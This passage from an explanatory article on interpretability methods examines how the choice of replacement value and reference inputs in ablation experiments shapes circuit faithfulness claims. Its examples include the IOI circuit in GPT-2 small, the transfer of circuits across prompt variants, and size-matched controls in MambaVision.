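The rate in the whole second population is 0.33. Setting everyone's cholesterol to Medium therefore raises the risk by about 13 percentage points in the first population and lowers it by about 2 in the second, although HDL and LDL affect the heart in the same way in both. (These figures and those in the next table are calculated from Spirtes and Scheines' probabilities, apart from the assumed 60%.)

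The people who receive the treatment correspond to the evaluation distribution, and the mixture they receive corresponds to the reference distribution. The two can come from different populations. For example, doctors might give the second population a drug that reproduces the first population's mixture. The table shows the change in the rate of heart disease for each combination.

| People treated | First population's mixture | Second population's mixture |
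|---|---|---|
| First population | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Second population | +0.28 | −0.02 |

Statisticians call this kind of treatment a stochastic intervention, because it sets a variable to a random draw from a chosen distribution. Spirtes and Scheines define a manipulation as forcing a probability distribution on a variable. Setting the variable to a single value means giving that value a probability of 1. Resample ablation is also a stochastic intervention, and the reference inputs determine its distribution.

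Effect modification means that an effect differs between groups. In the made-up head, grammatical number is an effect modifier. With a reference that is 25% plural, resampling the head has an effect of 3 on plural sentences and 1 on singular ones. We can use these two figures to calculate the effect for a different mixture of test sentences. If 10% are plural, it is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Statisticians use the term "transport" for carrying a result over to another population in this way.

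In medicine, transporting an effect from one population to another requires assuming that people in the same group respond alike in both, which may be false if the populations differ in ways nobody measured. In a network, the effect for a given test input and replacement input is always the same, so only the frequencies of these pairs can change. However, researchers can't measure every pair, so they also have to group inputs, and the inputs in a group such as "plural sentences" may still differ in other ways. Researchers also can't use reweighting to estimate the effect on a kind of sentence that nobody tested.

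### What the reference inputs have in common

Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the reference inputs, because every replacement activation contains it. A broader set of reference inputs usually has less in common, so these ablations preserve less of the activation.

Suppose a component's output is the sum of three parts. It always adds 10. When the next word should be a name, it adds another 5, and also adds or subtracts 1 depending on which of two names is right. Its output on an IOI prompt is therefore 16 or 14. The table shows what different replacements remove, assuming names are rare in web text.

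| Replacement | Value | Constant on all text | Signal that a name comes next | Signal for which name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Average over web text | About 10 | Kept | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Average over IOI prompts with both answers | 15 | Kept | Kept | Removed |

"Mean ablation" is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter specifies the reference distribution. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given. In the made-up component, an average over web text would remove the decision, like zero ablation, but keep the constant that later layers may need. But an average over such varied text may not resemble the component's activation on any particular input.

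The usual IOI metric might not detect the loss of this decision, because the logit difference stays the same when both names' logits shift by the same amount. The loss would show up in the probability of "Mary".

Miller and colleagues show that constants matter in a small transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler, Tracr, converted a short program into its weights. Their X-Proportion model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

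The model has two layers, but it uses only the MLP in the first and the attention head in the second. One connection runs directly from the input to this head, and the head uses it only for the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every string, so copying the connection's activation from another string preserves this information, but setting the activation to zero removes it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

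This difference affected an earlier evaluation of three automated methods for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues (2023) defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit exactly, in this model and in another that reverses a list.

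Even when we know the program, the correct circuit depends on whether we treat tracking positions as part of the task. The resampling result also depends on taking each replacement from the same position in the other string. If the replacements came from random positions, the circuit would include the connection again.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

A similar choice arises in methods that explain a model's prediction by replacing some of its inputs with random values. These values can come from the marginal distribution, which covers all cases, or from a conditional distribution, which covers only cases that resemble the current one in some respect.

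Suppose a model receives a person's income and postcode but uses only income. In the data, people with high incomes always live in expensive postcodes, and people with low incomes never do. To see what the postcode contributes, a researcher replaces the income with a random draw. If the draw comes from people in the same postcode, the prediction still varies with the postcode, so the postcode seems to matter. If the draw comes from everyone, the average prediction is the same for both kinds of postcode, which correctly shows that the model ignores postcode.

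*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) defends marginal draws on the grounds that the question is what happens when someone intervenes on the model's inputs. Critics object that marginal draws create cases that never occur, such as a person with a low income in an expensive postcode. If a model contained a rule that applied only to such people, the rule would never affect a real prediction, but it could greatly affect the explanation.

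In resample ablation, the replacement doesn't depend on the test input, so it is a marginal draw from the reference distribution. Causal scrubbing uses conditional draws for the components that an explanation covers. If the explanation is that a head detects plural subjects, the replacement for a sentence with a plural subject comes from another such sentence.

Whether a draw is marginal or conditional depends partly on the population it is compared with. Random draws from IOI prompts are marginal with respect to those prompts but conditional with respect to text in general, since they come only from sentences about two people and a gift or a purchase. An experimenter could condition further on the template, then on the order of the names, and finally on the whole input. Conditioning on the whole input leaves only the original activation, so the ablation does nothing.

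Conditioning on more features produces fewer unnatural combinations but preserves more of what the component normally conveys. If the question is whether the network uses a component's information, Janzing and colleagues' argument favours marginal draws, because an ablation is supposed to break the link between the component and the current input. Their argument doesn't show which reference distribution to use, and their critics' concern about unnatural combinations still applies.

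### Differences between prompts within a task

Even the standard IOI prompts are a mixture of two forms, ABBA and BABA, each making up half of the templates' possible name orders. A is the indirect object and B is the subject. "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for" is an ABBA prompt, and swapping the first two names makes it BABA. Miller and colleagues repeated the original faithfulness test on each form separately, and the circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts. The overall score therefore depends on the proportion of each form in the test set.

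The number of reference prompts also matters, since the IOI circuit's score rose when activations were averaged over more prompts. In the earlier example of a component that outputs 4 or 6, replacing the output with the average of k random activations gives a loss of 1 + 1/k. This loss falls from 2 for a single activation, as in resample ablation, to about 1.14 for seven, and approaches the mean-ablation loss of 1 as k grows. If the metric responded linearly to the activation, the number of prompts would not affect the average result, so the rise in the IOI score suggests that the network's response was not linear.

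Scores also varied greatly between prompts. Under mean ablation, the middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. An average close to 100% could result from scores far above and far below it, so they recommend testing the worst case as well.

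Because the scores are percentages, they also depend on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues' method averages the logit differences first and then divides, which gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to almost 290%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the actual IOI prompts.

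The two calculations effectively describe different populations. Dividing the averages is the same as averaging the percentages with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. In this example, the first prompt gets about 98% of the weight. Averaging the percentages directly gives both prompts the same weight, even though the model barely prefers one name over the other on the second prompt.

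In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so a poor score could not result from averaging over prompts that need different circuits. They defined unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's score and the ideal score of 1. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger circuits reached about 80.

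The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero, because dividing by such a small number turns a modest error into a very large percentage. Before this division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. In the example above, the circuit misses by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.4 on the second.

Wu and colleagues also explain why the circuits missed a larger share of the full model's effect when that effect was small. On prompts with a larger effect, the most important connections contributed much more, while the minor ones contributed only slightly more. A circuit of fixed size omits the minor connections, which make up a larger share of a small effect. They suggest that an overall score should be more lenient on prompts with small effects, and dividing the averages does this.

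This explains the outliers well but accounts less well for the wide spread in the middle half of the IOI scores. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task is 3.56, so few of those prompts are likely to have a denominator near zero. Some of the variation probably reflects real differences in how well the circuit reproduces the model.

The components that matter can also vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani measured how much of each example's circuit was also in the whole task's circuit. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median was 88.6% with one scoring method and 78.4% with the other. For individual neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. A task's neuron circuit therefore describes what many examples share, which is a small fraction of what seems to matter on any one of them. Some of the variation may be noise, since the scoring methods only estimate each neuron's effect.

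### Do circuits hold on new prompts?

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a high score on a varied set of prompts means that one circuit handles them all in the same way. They mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the prompt states that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the model has to output what box D contains.

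A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 28% of this combined circuit's connections were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two largely different mechanisms, which a reader could not tell from the combined circuit's scores.

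Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the number of people in an IOI prompt or the position of the object in question. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 new prompts from that variant and from related ones. A transfer to a related variant counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise. The table counts the results for pairs of variants across three models.

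| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The largest group transferred in only one, and this result is the hardest to interpret because one variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two may only partly overlap. The criterion also counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure, so some of these differences may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Prompts that always ask about the first object can't show which components the model needs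 only for later ones.

Wu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing the most important connections in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and the important connections overlapped considerably within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because there is no limit to the number of possible templates.

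Training models to have few nonzero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been using the same few components for more purposes.

Differences between prompts also appear with a method that uses no reference inputs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used a single run of the model on each prompt to trace which earlier signals cause each attention head to attend to a particular word. In GPT-2, the resulting IOI circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, which fits the difference between ABBA and BABA scores. In Pythia 160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. The choice of reference prompts can't explain these differences.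 However, the method still has a replacement value of zero, because it tests a signal by subtracting it.

Franco and colleagues also traced IOI circuits in several languages. The models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits for two prompts can therefore look similar when researchers list only the components, even though the components pass on different information.

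Some circuits also work well on prompts other than those used to find them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that generalises to other artificial templates and to more natural sentences. The circuit scored 83% on its original template and between 81% and 88% on most of six altered versions, the exception being the one that added an adverb before the verb. Copying the circuit's activations between templates also usually controlled the verb, but activations from the simplest template didn't work well in the others.

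This doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues' result. They compared the connections that ranked highest on each prompt, whereas the agreement study tested whether a fixed circuit still worked. A circuit can be sufficient on a new template even if other connections rank higher there. The results show that low overlap between circuits is not enough to predict that an intervention will fail.

A circuit may also fail to transfer because the model can't do the new version of the task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares problems written in numerals with the same problems in three verbal formats. Models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they didn't use their numeral circuit on it, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did. The limits of the circuit largely matched the limits of the model's ability here, so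 a low score on the new format would not mean the researchers had misidentified the circuit.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, instead of relying on human judgement to group prompts. But a circuit would then apply to its whole task by definition, so saying that it does would be informative only if researchers could tell in advance which new prompts belonged to the set. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this.

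Rai and colleagues tried to find such sets by grouping prompts by which connections seemed important on each one. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, the groups largely separated the two variants, even though the method used no labels for individual prompts. Circuits found from the groups clearly applied to different variants in four of the seven cases. For the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random.

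## How should a replacement value be chosen and reported?

Researchers should choose the replacement value and the reference inputs based on the claim they want to test. For each of four common claims, the table lists the value and inputs to use and the result that would count against the claim.

| Claim | Replacement value and reference inputs | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
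| The model needs this component at all | Zero, which requires no reference inputs | The model performs as well as before |
| The component's variation across inputs matters | Its activation on random inputs from the evaluation distribution | The output stays the same on each input, whichever activation replaces the original |
| The component carries one specified piece of information | Its activation on a paired input that differs only in that information | The replacement has no effect |
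| A circuit is enough without the rest of the model | For everything outside the circuit, averages or random activations from inputs that vary everything the circuit should handle | The circuit's output departs from the full model's, on average or on many individual inputs |

Even if a model passes the first test, it may normally use the component, as GPT-2 small does with its main name movers. If performance falls, optimal ablation can help show whether the model needs the component to respond to each input or only to supply a constant.

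Park and colleagues say they used zero ablation because they wanted to know what happens when a group of attention heads is completely off. They treat a large fall in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads in that sense. They had also tried mean ablation on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. Ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, but so did ablating five heads from the original model's circuit, and they considered this test too weak to separate the groups. They also had trouble finding suitable reference inputs, because their prompts varied widely in length and content. The trouble with reference inputs is a good reason to avoid the mean, but the lack of separation is not, because the two groups may matter equally. With zeros, the reasoning heads mattered more on two of the four tests and the other group mattered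 more on the other two.

When a claim is about specific information, the wording of the paired prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by varying an IOI prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives something away.

| Names in the replacement prompt | What differs from "John and Mary … John" |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | One of the names |
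| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the right answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and whether one is repeated |

Suppose a researcher claims that a head carries only the position of the repeated name. Copying its output from "John and Mary … Mary" should then affect the answer, but copying it from "Mary and John … Mary" should not.

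Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these for exploring what components do, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. If every reference prompt repeats a name, for example, the components outside the circuit will still carry information about the repetition, so the circuit can pass the test without detecting the repetition itself.

Even a good test of sufficiency doesn't show that a circuit is as small as possible, since the full model would pass too. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore tested separately whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits they tested, those built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

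### Six choices and seven studies

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices, one of which is the replacement value. The researcher also chooses the granularity (how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons) and the component type (whether to replace a part's whole output, one connection or a complete path). The other three choices are the token positions, the direction (removing a signal from an intact run or restoring it in a corrupted one) and the set to replace (the circuit or everything outside it).

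Miller and colleagues used this list to compare seven studies. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall, and Wang and colleagues studied IOI. The other four studies appeared in 2023. Conmy and colleagues worked on automated circuit discovery, Heimersheim and Janiak on Python documentation, Hanna and colleagues on comparing years, and Nanda and colleagues on athletes' sports.

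| Subject | Granularity | Component type | Source of value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Whole output | Intact prompt | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Whole output | Intact prompt | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Whole output (paths for discovery) | Mean | Specific | Remove | Outside circuit |
| Automated discovery | Heads, MLPs | Connection | Corrupted prompt | All | Remove | Outside circuit |
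| Python documentation | Heads | Whole output | Intact prompt | All (specific for discovery) | Restore | Circuit |
| Comparing years | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Remove | Outside circuit |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Remove | Outside circuit |

All the rows are different, although the last two differ only in token positions. That difference can matter, since the circuit's score consistently fell when Miller and colleagues ablated the IOI model at every position instead of only at those the circuit's description leaves out.

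Restoring a circuit also tests something different from removing everything else. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's activation in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", because that activation already includes the head's effect. A circuit that left out the head would therefore pass this test, but it would fail if the researcher ran the model on the intact prompt and corrupted everything outside the circuit.

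Brief descriptions of these procedures are easy to get wrong. Miller and colleagues list the Python study as restoring the circuit in their comparison, but in their appendix they describe it as ablating everything outside the circuit.

### Rewriting "the IOI circuit is 87% faithful"

The six choices don't cover everything that affects a score. A full statement also needs the test prompts, the reference prompts and the metric. For the IOI circuit, it could read:

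Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts in both name orders. At each token position, they replaced the whole output of every attention head that the circuit does not include there. Each replacement was the head's average output at that position over about seven ABC prompts per template. The MLPs ran as usual. The average logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

This version makes clear that the test doesn't require the circuit to supply whatever ABC and IOI prompts share, and that the circuit can use the MLPs. It also makes clear that the 87% is a comparison of two averages, not the share of prompts on which the circuit works. An abstract could use a shorter version: "With other heads' outputs set to averages over ABC prompts, the circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI."

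It also helps to say what the replacement preserves. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this for models that use heart ultrasound to estimate the fraction of its blood a ventricle pumps out with each beat. The researchers replaced the ventricle in the image with a patch of similar local brightness but no recognisable structure, so they explain that their test measures dependence on the ventricle's structure. A model that used only the location of the dark region, which the patch preserves, would count as not using the ventricle at all. They recommend reporting the ablation with its control and its reliability.

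### Controls of matched size

Some of the damage from an ablation might occur whichever components the researcher chose. Li and Subramani allowed for this by subtracting the damage caused by ablating the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. But this control doesn't show whether the damage comes from losing what the components computed or from disturbing a sensitive part of the network.

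Kousar and Zia separate these two explanations in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Replacing a block's output with its average changes the residual stream by

Δ = average output − original output.

The control applies the ablation's changes to the stream in a shuffled order. If the ablation would change three numbers by 2, −1 and 0, the control might change them by −1, 0 and 2. The disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

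Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision on 50,000 images. In the smallest, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The controls, averaged over ten shuffles per block, lowered it by almost the same amount, with a mean difference of −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to 0.016). The most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but its control lowered it by 1.29. This mainly shows that the network is sensitive to any disturbance at that block, whereas an ordinary analysis would rank the block as the most important.

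The test can detect a difference when there is one. In two models without Mamba blocks, some ablations did more damage than their controls, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. Part of the contrast with MambaVision is because ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage. On a scale where 0 means that the controls reproduce each block's damage and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage, the smallest MambaVision model scored 0.20, Swin-T 0.24 and DeiT-Small 0.91.

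Kousar and Zia found that the blocks' computations mattered more when they ablated several blocks together. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while a control that also preserved how the blocks' disturbances lined up lowered it by 7.8. Testing one block at a time had missed most of this effect.

In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffling control did far more damage than the real ablation (10.1 points against 1.4), probably because it moved large changes to positions where values are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control that keeps each value in place but randomly flips signs. A single shuffle can also mislead. For three blocks in the largest MambaVision model, ablation seemed to do more damage than the control after one shuffle, but the difference was no longer significant after ten.

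Researchers can also measure what happens between the ablation and the output. When Kousar and Zia removed all the attention blocks from the smallest model, the residual stream after the last block moved by 0.47 of its usual size, compared with 0.29 in the control, so the network had amplified the loss of what the blocks computed. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring how much a name-mover head attends to the indirect object to see whether an earlier ablation affects that head. If the model's answer doesn't change, researchers should check whether backup heads have become more active. If it does, they can repeat the run with later neurons held within their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did.

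### When to report several values

One replacement value is enough when the claim or the intended use determines what that value should be. In pruning, the intended use determines it because the replacement stays in the model. When a claim is about one piece of information, the claim determines which paired prompts should supply the value.

The claim "the model needs this head's information" doesn't specify which replacement value to use, so researchers should report a range of results, as Spirtes and Scheines recommend for ambiguous manipulations. For the made-up head that signals whether a subject is plural, researchers could report losses of 0.25 with the best constant and 0.57 with resampling.

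Researchers who claim that the rest of the model doesn't matter should also test several replacement values, since it is evidence against the claim if any reasonable replacement harms performance. If the circuit passes with averages but fails with random activations, they should report both results and investigate why they differ.

Agreement between results from two replacement values is weak evidence if the values share a flaw. For example, ablating with either an average over IOI prompts or activations from random IOI prompts would miss a head that signals only that a name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. Zero or an average over ABC prompts would be a better second value.

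In the smallest MambaVision model, for example, mean and resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. This agreement is weaker support for the ranking than it looks, because the shuffled controls produced a similar ranking, which had a correlation of 0.83 with the one from mean ablation. Both methods disturb the same sensitive places, but resampling disturbs them more, typically by a factor of about √2.

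Poorly matched reference inputs can also hide a difference between an ablation and its control. When Kousar and Zia gave the smallest model larger images, ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the control when they computed the averages from images of the new size. The difference disappeared when they reused averages from smaller images.

### The disagreement over standards

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying activations from a changed prompt in most situations, rather than using zeros or averages. This gives researchers more control and tends to keep activations closer to natural ones. They also advise trying several changed prompts and several metrics. Zhang and Nanda similarly recommend swapping key words instead of adding noise. They suspect that noise gives unreliable results because it causes unnatural behaviour, but describe their evidence for this as tentative.

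Miller and colleagues don't prescribe a single method. They argue that a set of prompts doesn't determine a correct circuit until the researcher has also chosen the ablation and the metric, because these choices partly define the task. They insist that researchers ablate connections when testing a circuit defined by connections, and ablate at particular positions when testing a circuit defined at those positions. Otherwise, they ask researchers to describe precisely the procedure and the task that the circuit should perform. Zhang and colleagues follow this approach by evaluating each circuit together with a stated rule for what they replace and where the replacement values come from.

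These positions often lead to the same experiment, because choosing a changed prompt also means choosing a question. If the claim is that a head carries the position of the repeated name, both support copying its activation from a prompt where that name is in a different position. They lead to different experiments when the claim is about removing a component completely, or when no suitable paired prompt exists. Miller and colleagues are right that the default doesn't answer the question in those cases.

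However, if the question determines the value, researchers can pick whichever question gives the best score. To prevent this, they can write down the claim, the replacement value and the result that would count against the claim, all before running the test. A common default would still make studies easier to compare, so researchers whose claim requires a different value could report the default result alongside their own.
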